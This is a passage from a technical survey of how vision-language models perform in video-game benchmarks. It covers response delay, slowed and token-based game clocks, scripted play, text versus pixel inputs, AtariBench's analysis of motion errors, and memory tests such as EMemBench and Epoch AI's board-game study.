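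3. A fresh agent, which cannot edit the program, runs the game and looks for faults. It also looks for ways to avoid acting in time, such as a brake that stops the moving parts or a motion that repeats, so that a player could work out the whole solution beforehand.
4. The second agent fixes the problems, and a new auditor checks again until the game passes.

Aggarwal and Welleck had to replace or revise 87 of the 100 minigames because earlier versions either did not require the player to act in time or let the player get around that requirement.

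Each minigame also has a version without time pressure, with the same goal, controls, difficulty and information. In that version of the keyboard game, the keys stay in place while the agent decides. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model passed at the highest difficulty.

| Model | Live minigames | Counterparts without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high reasoning effort | 9% | 66% |
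| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

Astra and Claude could do most of the tasks when they had time. The two Qwen models could do almost none of them even with time, so speed was not their main problem.

Aggarwal and Welleck then slowed the live minigames down without changing the model. At 16 times slower, for instance, the game advances one second for every 16 seconds of real time. The middle column of the next table shows how much game time passes while the model takes ten seconds to answer.

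| Speed of the game | Game time during a ten-second answer | Tasks Astra passed, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | 0 | 75% |

This is strong evidence that slow responses keep Astra from showing much of what it can do. The tasks, the model and the screenshots were the same at every speed, so the rise from 9% to 75% must come from the extra time. The largest jump, from 17% to 48%, came when the game went from 4 to 16 times slower than normal, which cut the game time that passes during a ten-second response from 2.5 seconds to about 0.6.

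In live play, raising reasoning effort from low to extra-high added one passed task out of 100, which could easily be chance. When the game ran 64 times slower, the same change raised the pass rate from 42% to 57%, and in paused play it raised the rate from 58% to 75%. Longer reasoning improves the choice of action, but in a live game it also means the agent acts on an older screen.

### The failures that extra time did not fix

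Astra still failed a quarter of the tasks when the game waited for it, so delay can't explain those failures. Aggarwal and Welleck looked for other causes mainly by testing the weaker GPT-6 Luna, whose results may not carry over to Astra. In many of the minigames, the player has to work out how the controls and the world work. When Luna received a written rulebook for these games, its live pass rate rose from 11.3% to 16.2%, averaged over all five difficulty levels. Luna also did worse on paused tasks that combined more skills. It passed 55.6% of those that required one of four listed abilities, such as understanding a three-dimensional scene or planning, and 23.2% of those that required all four.

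Luna also had trouble following change over time. The counterparts don't require quick answers, but many still contain moving scenes. Pausing raised Luna's pass rate on those from 20.4% to 31.4%. On counterparts that didn't require reasoning about change, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The same difficulty probably also explains why Astra did better on the paused minigames (75%) than on the counterparts (66%), which ran without a pause.

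The gap of 18 percentage points between Astra's results in play slowed 64 times and in paused play is harder to interpret. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as the scene changes at all. The gap could also arise because a few answers took much longer than ten seconds. At that speed, almost a second of game time still passes during an answer that takes a minute, which is long enough for the agent to miss a moving key.

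For comparison, one of the researchers played 20 of the minigames without having seen them before and passed nine, averaging 2.2 minutes each. Astra took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 per attempt. The 95% confidence interval for the human pass rate runs from about 23% to 68%, so the person was clearly better than Astra playing live, but one person and 20 tasks are too few to tell whether Astra with the pause is better than people.

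GPT-6 Astra built and audited the games, then got the best score on them. It may have produced games that happen to suit it, or missed faults that a different auditor would notice. The solver doesn't fully protect against this, because it reads the hidden state, so it can't confirm that the screen shows everything a player needs to win.

### Letting the model write code

In another experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck let the models write and run programs during the game. The programs could request screenshots and send mouse and keyboard actions, but could not read the game's code or hidden state. Astra's live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Its pass rate on the counterparts rose only from 66% to 74%, so the programs mainly helped it deal with time. Luna, a weaker programmer, rose from 1% to 5% live.

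In two games, Astra worked out what had to happen and wrote an ordinary program to do the part that needed quick reactions. In the keyboard game, its script searched each screenshot for the picture of the next key and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. In Clockwork Clutch Safe, where the player must line up moving gears, its script followed marks on the gears, estimated their motion and released the clutch at the right moment.

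Whether the 31% counts as Astra's own score depends on what the test is for. If the goal is to get the task done, the script is a good solution. The 9% is a better measure of how well a VLM perceives and acts in a changing scene, because in the runs with code the script does the perceiving and acting. Even with code, Astra remained far below its paused score. Scripts are hard to write when the important part of the picture is difficult to detect automatically or when the model can't prepare for what is coming.

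### Seconds, tokens and the computer that runs the model

The delay before an action takes effect is roughly

delay = *n* × *c* + *d*,

where *n* is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, *c* is the time per token, and *d* is everything else, such as processing the image, sending data over the network and waiting for the game's next step. The model determines *n*. The time *c* depends partly on the model's size, but also on the chips it runs on, the provider's software and how many other customers are using the same machines. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model the same live game and get different scores.

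Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, measured such an effect in ViZDoom, a research version of *Doom*. They trained a small program to imitate a hand-written "teacher" that reads the exact positions of the enemies. The small program usually decides in about 2 milliseconds, and the game takes a step every 28.6. They compared how accurately three players shot:

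- the teacher with no added delay;
- the same teacher, made to wait before every decision for a reply from the small program's server, which it then ignored;
- the small program itself.

The first two players follow the same decision rules, so the difference in their accuracy shows the effect of waiting. The last two have about the same delay, so the difference in their accuracy shows the effect of worse decisions. In three studies on a Windows computer, waiting lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points and worse decisions lowered it by 6.3 to 8.6. On a Linux computer that kept time more reliably, waiting had no measurable effect and worse decisions still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, so changing the computer removed about half of the loss. The small program isn't a VLM, however. For a VLM that takes ten seconds, irregularities of a few milliseconds hardly matter, and the speed of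 the provider's servers matters much more.

Experiments can reduce the effect of hardware speed by advancing the game clock according to tokens instead of seconds. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this for three games described in text in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did it with screenshots in *Realtime-Bench*, which is unrelated to the similarly named RealtimeBench of Pan and colleagues. Their benchmark has 30 tasks on imitation websites, such as winning an auction, and 20 in games. The agent gets one screenshot per second of simulated time, with labels added to clickable elements, so it doesn't play from raw pixels alone.

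If the model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the token clock moves the game forward by

Δ*t* = *n* / (*B* × *f*),

where *f* is the number of screenshots per simulated second and *B* is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots. In the main experiments *f* is 1 and *B* is 64, so 64 tokens cost one second. In a game of Gomoku, a board game in which the player tries to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 1,501 tokens on its first move. That took 12.5 seconds in real time, and the model missed the ten-second limit. The token clock would have charged it 1,501 / 64 ≈ 23.5 seconds, however fast the server was.

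Tang and colleagues ran six models under all three clocks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the game paused, 30% under the token clock and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. Both lost more than half of their successes under the token clock, which ignores server speed. Claude's score fell further in real time, probably because its responses took longer than they would at the token clock's rate of 64 tokens a second. GPT-Realtime-2, a model designed for fast conversation, ranked third of the six in real time but fifth under the token clock, so its real-time rank depended partly on fast servers.

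More reasoning helped all six models when the game paused. Under the token clock, it lowered Claude's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. With only 50 tasks, differences of this size are uncertain, but they fit Aggarwal and Welleck's finding that longer reasoning helps much less when the game keeps running.

A model's score under the token clock depends on more than its ability. Wen and colleagues warn that models divide text into tokens differently, which can make comparisons between them unfair. The clock also advances by the same amount per token for small and large models, although a small model would normally be faster on the same chips. It can't include decision models that report no token count, such as Jev. Scores also depend on how many tokens the experimenters count as one second. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks when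 a second equaled 32 tokens, 44% when it equaled 64, and 62% when tokens used no game time.

| Clock | What moves the game forward | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real time (wall clock) | Seconds | Choice of actions, amount of reasoning, speed of the servers and of the computer running the game |
| Slowed | A fraction of each second | The same, but each delay costs less |
| Measured delay, added after a pause (*OmniGameArena*) | The response time the researchers recorded | Choice of actions, amount of reasoning, speed of the servers |
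| Tokens | Tokens the model generates | Choice of actions, amount of reasoning |
| Paused | The agent's actions | Choice of actions |

Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks in real time. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted about every 0.9 seconds, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the websites, the best agent succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute people's low score to the time they need to understand long instructions and unfamiliar rules. An average over all 50 tasks would hide how much better people were at the games.

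An AI judge then sorted 2,326 failed real-time attempts by their main cause. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 13% to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. In one such misjudgment, in a driving game, GPT-6 Astra identified a gap in the road ahead and clear road to the right, but chose to wait for a second and crashed. A faster server would not have helped, since the model had time to steer.

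### Programs written in advance

If a model is too slow to play a game, it can write a program that plays for it. Tong and colleagues tested this with PlayScriptBench, a set of 16 browser games that includes *Flappy Bird*, *Pac-Man* and *Tetris*. The game stays paused while the model works. The model first tries the game out, then writes code to read the screen, work out useful facts such as where the nearest obstacle is, and choose the moves. The finished program plays at full speed without calling the model again.

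The main results relied on code, supplied by the researchers, that read the screen correctly. With that code, the program written by Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 0.600 on a scale where 0 is the worst model's result in each game and 1 is the best model's. It averaged 0.052 when it had to use its own code to read the screen. The same change lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 0.255 to 0.013.

Tong and colleagues also had Qwen 3.6 Plus play in the usual way, looking at the screen repeatedly during the game. This took about 2,141 calls to the model per game over ten runs, compared with five for writing the program. They report that the program scored 68% higher, but acknowledge that it had correct readings and the model in the loop did not. When both depended on the model's own reading of the screen, playing in the loop scored 0.357 and the program scored 0.052. Writing a program removes the delay and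 most of the calls to the model, but it requires the model to write code that reads the screen, which the models in this test did badly.

Astra's scripts in Gym-Anything-RT worked better, perhaps because Astra is a stronger model and could change a script during the game when it failed. The programs in PlayScriptBench have to handle everything that happens in the game without further help from the model.

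### A fast model and a slow one

Another approach, AgileThinker, developed by Wen and colleagues, uses two models. A slow model reasons continuously about a plan. Near the end of each game step, a quick model picks a move using the latest state and whatever the slow model has written so far. The slow model may be working from an old position, but much of what it writes is still useful. In a game of *Snake*, its reasoning included a warning that eating the nearest apple would lead into a trap, and the quick model could use this warning before the plan was finished.

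Wen and colleagues tested AgileThinker, an agent that runs a slow and a quick DeepSeek model side by side, on a road-crossing game, a cooking game and *Snake*, all described in text and run by a token clock. The slow model alone averaged 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. AgileThinker fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The quick model alone coped with time pressure, but dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while AgileThinker dropped from 0.88 to 0.50. Because it runs both models, AgileThinker does more computing than either one alone in the same amount of game time.

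Pan and colleagues had the slow reasoning done between attempts instead of during play. GPT-6.1-sol studies how Jev failed, tries out corrections from saved positions in paused games, and writes short instructions. A typical one for *Mario* is to release the jump button before jumping again. New instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average on the final test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, for about $24 in fees. Instructions based only on reading about Jev's failures didn't help, leaving the average at 13.08 after one round, while those that had also gone through practice by both models raised it to 19.35.

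The same instructions helped three other models on average, including one language model, so they contain knowledge about the games and not only about Jev's habits. But they cover the six types of game Jev had practised and would be of little use in an unfamiliar one. A score achieved with them measures memorised game knowledge as well as ability.

### Training a model to think for the right length of time

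The approaches so far leave the models themselves unchanged. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by RL to decide for itself when to stop thinking. They used versions of *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road, and *Snake*, with a token clock. Their method has three parts:

- The model trains in games that keep running while it reasons.
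- Each new state of the game appears in the middle of the model's reasoning, so that it can change its mind before it acts.
- The game starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and speeds up during training.

The table shows the results at 50 tokens per step when the frog has to cross the road and come back, a task that was not part of the training.

| Training | Won | Lost because the model did not act in time | Lost through a bad move |
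|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning per move | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on a game that paused while it thought never made a bad move, but cars hit the frog every time while the model was still thinking. The fixed limit on thinking prevented this but led to hasty mistakes. With the full method, the model could think longer when it was safe to do so and act sooner otherwise. In *Snake*, most of the model's ability to handle the fastest games on the trained tasks came from running the clock during training and gradually speeding it up.

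Schneider and colleagues also built an AgileThinker agent from the model trained with the game paused while it thought. Across both games and all speeds, it averaged 18% of the available reward on held-out tasks, compared with 83% for their method. They tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and AgileThinker might do better with stronger ones. The games were simple and two-dimensional, time was measured in tokens, and the held-out tasks were variations on the two games the model had practised. Nobody has yet shown that the same training works for a large VLM playing from the screen.

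### Is delay an engineering problem or a lack of skill?

One view is that delay is an engineering problem that reveals little about intelligence. The slowdown experiment supports this because running a game 16 times slower is almost the same for a model as running the model 16 times faster. A version of Astra with the same abilities and much faster servers would therefore pass roughly 48% of the live minigames instead of 9%. On this view, a test of perception or planning should stop the clock, as AtariBench does, and leave speed to chip designers.

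The opposing view is that acting in time is part of playing well. A good player notices when there is no time to think, prepares during quiet moments and aims at where a target will be. These skills don't matter if the game pauses until the player acts. The best evidence for this view comes from Schneider and colleagues, who trained the same model on *Frogger* in three ways under the same token clock and got win rates ranging from 0% to 69%. Claude's lower score with more reasoning under the token clock also supports this view, because hardware doesn't determine how many tokens a model uses before it moves.

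Each view is right about a different part of the delay. The time per token depends mostly on engineering and will change as hardware improves. Judging how many tokens to use, and allowing for the time they take, is a skill that paused play cannot measure. A low score in real time is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan, and a high score in paused play is weak evidence that it could play the same game live. Chess has long handled a similar problem with separate ratings for slow and fast games. Benchmarks could likewise report paused and live scores side by side, along with the response time and the provider that served the model.

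## Tests that compare text with pixels or isolate one skill

A VLM that does badly at a game on the screen may have misread the picture, or it may be just as bad at the game when given a written description. Researchers can check by giving the same model the same game as images and as text. They can also test one skill at a time, such as judging which way a ball is moving. In all the tests below, the game waits for the model's answer, so a slow response doesn't lower its score.

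### The same games with and without pictures

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, put together six research games that a model can play from text:

- BabyAI, in which the player finds and moves objects in simple rooms
- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on *Minecraft*
- TextWorld, a set of text adventures
- Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which pushing blocks with words on them changes the rules
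- MiniHack, a set of short dungeon tasks
- NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master

A program generates a new world for each attempt, so a memorised route is no use, although general knowledge of NetHack can still help.

In the text-only mode, the harness describes the scene in phrases such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". The other mode adds a picture of the scene to the same description, so it doesn't test play from pixels alone. A model could do equally well in both modes by ignoring the picture.

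The table shows average progress, where 100% would mean completing everything. The published averages for the two modes cover different games, because TextWorld has no pictures and counts only towards the text-only average, so the table leaves TextWorld out of both.

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |
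| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |

Three models did clearly worse with the picture. Claude's improvement is less certain, because each average has a standard error of about two points. The description already contained the facts needed to play, so the three models lost points because the picture distracted them or contradicted what they had read. This is good evidence that they combined images and text badly, but it doesn't show much about how well they would have played from the picture alone.

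Paglieri and colleagues suspected that Crafter's flat tiles looked too unlike the images in the models' training data. They redrew the game with *Minecraft*'s three-dimensional graphics, which are all over the internet. Six of the seven models then scored lower than before, so unfamiliar graphics were probably not the main problem. (A three-dimensional view also makes it harder to count squares, which may have cancelled out any benefit.)

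Models also failed in many ways in the text-only games. In TextWorld, models looking for a coin in a large house went back to rooms they had already searched and missed others entirely. No model solved any of MiniHack's box-pushing puzzles, where one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The knowing-doing gap also appeared without images. In NetHack, models often died from eating rotten food, although Paglieri and colleagues found that the same models called it dangerous when asked in a separate conversation.

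Scores have since risen considerably. In 2024 the best text-only results were 33.1% in Crafter and 1.6% in NetHack. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard scores from mid-2026, in which Gemini 3 Pro reached 57.3% in Crafter, 40.0% in MiniHack and 6.8% in NetHack. The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 65% in MiniHack when other researchers ran it with BALROG's original text. NetHack remained hard for every model on *AutoMem*'s list, even in text.

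### A map, a list and a picture

A written version of a game can be easier or harder than the picture, depending on how it describes where things are. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, showed this with Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with nine floors to explore. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same game in three formats:

- The coordinate list is the game's original text format. It names the contents of all 99 visible squares one after another, each with its distance from the player across and down.
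- The character map puts one symbol on the page for each square, so that a tree two squares to the left of the player appears two symbols to the left. A key explains the symbols.
- The picture is the ordinary game screen.

Sol earned 0.3% of the maximum reward with the list, 3.7% with the picture and 11.4% with the map. The list and the map are both text, so whether Sol appears to play better from text or from images depends on which of them is compared with the picture.

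The model probably did best with the map because a player needs to know what is next to what. The map shows this directly, while with the list the model has to reconstruct it from 99 pairs of numbers, and with the picture it has to recognise each object first. The two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, also did best with the map. But each average comes from only five games, and the map format also gave the model its exact row and column in the world, which helps it find its way back to a place.

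Creus Castanyer and colleagues then gave five models character maps for four of the BALROG games. Across the 20 combinations of model and game, the average score rose in twelve, stayed the same in five and fell in three. Astra gained the most, from 65% to 85% in MiniHack. The original text for that game already included a character map, so small differences in layout can evidently matter a lot.

*VisGym* (2026) compares pictures with drawings made of text characters in four puzzles. GPT-5 did better with the text drawings in most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text in one puzzle, worse in another, and showed no significant difference in the other two. In a matchstick equation puzzle, every model did substantially better with the picture, probably because the text version distorted the digits. Open models struggled in both formats,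 so better vision alone would not have been enough for them to do well.

*Agentick* (2026) lets researchers routinely compare how agents perform with text and with pixels. Each of its 37 tasks presents the same moment in five formats, including a map made of text characters, ordinary sentences and a picture, while the rules and possible actions stay the same.

These experiments support the claim that text can hide a weakness in perception. Sol faced the same decisions, rules and goals with the map and with the picture, but its score was two thirds lower with the picture. The experiments also show that "text" is too vague a term for the comparison. To measure how much worse a model does when it relies on vision, a researcher has to compare the picture with the best written version available, rather than whichever one the game supplies.

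### Switching aids on and off

Researchers can also locate a weakness by helping the model with one skill and measuring how much its score rises. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning that researchers can switch on or off. The paper tested 13 models on six popular games, including platform games, puzzles and a story game. If a model improves greatly with the perception module on, it was probably having trouble getting information from the screen.

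The aids can depend on one another. If a model misreads the screen, its memory module will store wrong facts, so the module may appear worthless until the perception module is also on. Testing each aid only by itself would miss this.

Hu and colleagues found that the models were weak at extracting the game state from images, reflecting on past moves, reasoning about space and time, and handling long histories. They also compared the models' scores in each game with their scores on other tests, and found that different games correlate with different core abilities. These correlations are suggestive at best, because with 13 models a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so a game can correlate with a mathematics test without requiring any mathematics.

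Wu and colleagues measured the effect of better memory support in three of the BALROG games. The player was Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model that reads only text. It kept notes in files, deciding after each action what to write down and looking things up before choosing the next. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then read complete logs of Qwen's games, identified where the note-keeping had failed, and rewrote the harness. In NetHack, for example, the map file had filled up with thousands of duplicate entries that buried the useful ones, so the new version kept a single entry for each location. Finally, Wu and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen on its own best note-keeping decisions, leaving the copy that chose the moves unchanged.

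| Version of the agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only its last 16 observations | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.00% |
| Keeps files, original harness | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.42% |
| Keeps files, rewritten harness | 47.3% | 27.5% | 1.57% |
| The same, with training in note-keeping | 51.4% | 30.0% | 1.85% |

Rewriting the harness raised the scores two- to fourfold and brought this old model close to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 49.5%, 27.5% and 2.0% with BALROG's standard harness. Some of the gain may not be due to memory. The rewriting also changed the agent's prompts, which can carry advice about how to play, and Wu and colleagues kept a new version only if it scored higher on a fixed set of game worlds, which favours versions that suit those worlds. Even so, the model received no images, so the experiment makes it hard to argue that long games need pictures to expose poor memory.

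The Craftax experiment suggests that whether an aid helps also depends on the model's ability to use it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared a plain harness with one that maintained plans, landmarks and a summary of explored areas, and gave advice for each floor. As reasoning effort increased, Sol's score levelled off near 11% with the plain harness but kept rising with the richer one, reaching 15.8% at maximum effort. Astra reached 51.4% in a single game with the richer harness. Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had a higher average with the plain harness.

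### How AtariBench works

Most of the games discussed so far take place on grids, where things move one square at a time. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) test whether VLMs can follow continuous motion. They chose 20 Atari 2600 games in which movement matters, including *Breakout*, *Boxing*, *Freeway* and *Seaquest*, and tried each one themselves to make sure a person could understand it from a 30-second clip.

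The agent plays each game ten times, for 30 seconds of game time. It acts ten times a second because games can change quickly. In the shooter *Assault*, for example, an enemy projectile can appear and hit the player within a fifth of a second. The game pauses while the model chooses one to ten actions to carry out in a row. The model can therefore see a new screen every tenth of a second, or commit to a full second of actions before seeing another.

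If the player loses all its lives, the game restarts and the 30-second clock continues, so staying alive doesn't give a model more playing time. Fu and colleagues chose this rule after finding that scores depended too much on how cautiously a model played. Under the usual rule, where a game ends when the lives run out, adding a sentence to the prompt that made avoiding bombs the top priority raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score in the shooter *Phoenix* from 177.9 to 195.4.

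The models play almost entirely from pixels, but the prompt explains the game and its controls at some length, and the harness adds a line of text whenever the score changes or the player loses a life. Removing these lines made no detectable difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro in four games. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in *Breakout* fell from 2.3 points to 1.5 without them, because it sometimes lost the ball and never pressed the button that serves a new one.

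### Whether a game separates the models

VideoGameBench's scores were so close to zero that they could not rank the models. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues checked every game with three tests. They compared "settings", meaning a particular model at a particular level of reasoning effort, and measured differences with

*d* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / typical spread of scores within the groups.

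- The best setting has to beat a player that presses random buttons, with *d* of at least 0.8 and a difference too large to put down to chance.
- The top quarter of the settings has to beat the bottom quarter, again with *d* of at least 0.8.
- Differences between settings have to account for at least 14% of all the variation in scores, and be statistically significant.

A game is classed as strongly separable if it passes two or three of these tests, and weakly separable if it passes one. Eighteen of the 20 games were strongly separable, and the other two were weakly separable.

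Comparing the top and bottom quarters is a weak test on its own because it sorts the settings by score first. With ten runs each, even players of identical ability would show a *d* of about 0.8 by luck. The other two tests are more demanding, so the result for the 18 games looks sound. It means each game can be used to separate good players from bad ones, but not necessarily to rank two models that are close together.

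Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the VLMs, and the random player was near the bottom. Fu and colleagues also ran RL agents that other developers had trained on individual Atari games. These agents were available for 16 of the 20 games and came first in 14. Each had practised extensively on its own game, so the comparison mainly shows that the screen contains enough information to score higher than any of these VLMs did.

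### Errors in reading motion

To find out what went wrong, Fu and colleagues took frames from ten of the games and wrote questions about them. No play was involved. A perception question might ask how many yellow fish are on the screen, a motion question which way a fish is swimming across several frames, and a decision question which way to move the fishing line to catch it. Each category has 100 answers per model, from 20 questions asked five times. (The decision category uses ten situations, each with a short and a long prompt.)

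| Model and reasoning effort | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Some of the questions offer only two answers, so guessing would get a good number right. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified objects in single frames perfectly but got nearly a third of the motion questions wrong, a weakness that a test using only still images would not have revealed.

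Fu and colleagues used Sol only to judge the other models' games, and tested it on the questions to check that it was fit to do so. It scored 93% on motion, against 74% for the best player, which suggests that newer models have closed much of the gap. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because each category had only 20 questions. Answering a question about motion is also easier than acting on it in time to hit a ball.

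Sol then examined 300 turns from games by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found a visible mistake in 106 of them and assigned each to one main cause:

| Main cause | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging motion or where something would go | 41 | 39% |
| Choosing or carrying out a poor action | 27 | 25% |
| Misjudging positions | 19 | 18% |
| Missing or misidentifying an object | 15 | 14% |
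| Poor exploration or misunderstood rules | 4 | 4% |

In one *Breakout* turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the ball was moving down and right when it was moving down and left, then moved the paddle right five times. The shares are rough because a single judge produced them from one game per model and title, relying partly on explanations that may not reflect how the model chose its action. Still, motion was the biggest difficulty both in these shares and on the separate questions.

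More reasoning did not reliably help. Fu and colleagues had the judge review 50 failed turns by GPT-5.4 at high effort and 50 at low effort. At low effort, 12 failures were poor plans based on a correct reading of the screen, and 29 began with a misreading of where things were or how they were moving. At high effort, 3 were poor plans and 37 began with a misreading. At both levels, about 70% of the misreadings led to a bad action. This suggests that extra reasoning fixes poor plans more easily than it fixes misreadings. It doesn't show that high effort made the model see worse, because the sample contains only failures.

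### When a longer history makes play worse

AtariBench can give a model either of two kinds of memory. The standard one contains the model's last three turns, plus the last three turns in which it scored or lost a life, about 5,000 tokens in total. The alternative keeps everything since the start of the run, as in an ordinary chat, and can exceed 100,000 tokens. In tests of three Gemini models on three games, keeping the full history usually brought no improvement.

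Keeping the full history sometimes made play much worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played *Breakout* with the full history, it chose to do nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of each run, compared with 0.7% with the short history. The model kept repeating its earlier answer even as new frames arrived. Fu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Google's report on the Gemini Pokémon runs had noted something similar, but it did not compare the same game with and without the long history.

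A long history can also lead a model to report an object's old position as its current one. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, GPT-5.4 placed a blue car to the chicken's right, where earlier frames in the prompt had shown it, although the car had already passed to the left. Fu and colleagues collected 28 cases in which a model had misjudged a position, and queried the model again with and without the history. It made a position error in 11 cases when given all the earlier frames and in 3 when given only the current frame. The sample is small and the result only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it suggests that the earlier frames a player needs to see motion can also confuse it about where things are now.

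Written notes about the score caused a related problem. GPT-5.4 Mini kept firing straight up in *Assault* because an earlier line of text had reported a hit, although the remaining enemy was no longer overhead. Trusting old text too much accounted for 22.4% of failures in two weaker settings and 4.9% in two stronger ones, so stronger models seem to be better at prioritizing the current picture.

### Remembering one's own game

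*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory by questioning agents about games they have just played. The agent first plays up to 200 steps of either a text adventure or Crafter, which it sees as images with some text. A program then writes about 80 questions about that playthrough and works out the answers from the game's records. Since every agent plays differently, nobody can publish the answers in advance.

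The table gives results for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, with its complete game log in the prompt. The last column gives results for people who played the text adventures and could look up the same log while answering.

| Type of question | Example | GPT-5.1, text adventures | GPT-5.1, Crafter | People, text adventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | How many swords did you have at step 120? | 76.7% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
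| Several linked facts | What did you do four steps before you first slept? | 35.7% | 36.5% | 59.4% |
| Order of events | Did you get hungry before you first collected wood? | 54.1% | 43.7% | 76.0% |
| Position | Which way was the nearest lake at step 103? | 34.5% | 17.6% | 54.9% |
| Pattern | What was your longest run of upward moves? | 30.7% | 17.1% | 53.9% |
| All questions | – | 49.7% | 43.8% | 65.6% |

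Without the log, people scored only 23.2%, so this is closer to a test of finding and combining evidence in a long record than of ordinary human memory. GPT-5.1 was nearly as good as people at looking up a single fact but much worse at combining several.

Its accuracy on positions was half as high in Crafter as in the text adventures. This fits the idea that images make positions harder to remember, but the two scores come from different games and questions, so the gap may have another cause. People also did somewhat worse on Crafter (59.2% with the log), though only three people took that part.

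Li and colleagues also tested software that stores and retrieves memories for the agent. In the text adventures, the best such system raised the open model Qwen3-32B's score from 44.9% to 51.9%, the highest in the study, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. In Crafter the effects were small, and they were slightly negative for GPT-5.1. Some of the wrong answers resemble mistakes that players make during a game. For instance, agents counted every attempt to chop a tree as a piece of wood collected, or named the sand next to the player when asked about the square underneath.

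### A long game with almost no pictures

If failures of persistence came mainly from having to look at a screen, they should largely disappear in a text game. The research organisation Epoch AI in effect tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness that is played mostly with cards and requires very little spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the researchers preferred a text game so that weak vision could not be the main reason for a poor result. They also chose a fairly obscure game, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

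A model repeatedly plays the first five days of the game's story, keeping notes between attempts. Each attempt has 21 objectives and would take a person two to four hours. Only the last fifth of the attempts counts towards the score, so the model can use the rest to experiment.

In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 attempts and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. The reasons had nothing to do with vision:

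- The models took too much damage. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, which leaves time for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds. Random play loses 3.5.
- They hardly experimented. Players build their deck before each attempt, and the main choices allow 32 basic types. The best deck may be worth twice as many objectives as the worst, yet the models used their favourite type in at least half of their practice attempts, and in some cases in all of them.
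- They made limited use of advice. A written strategy guide, which ought to have replaced most of the learning, added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

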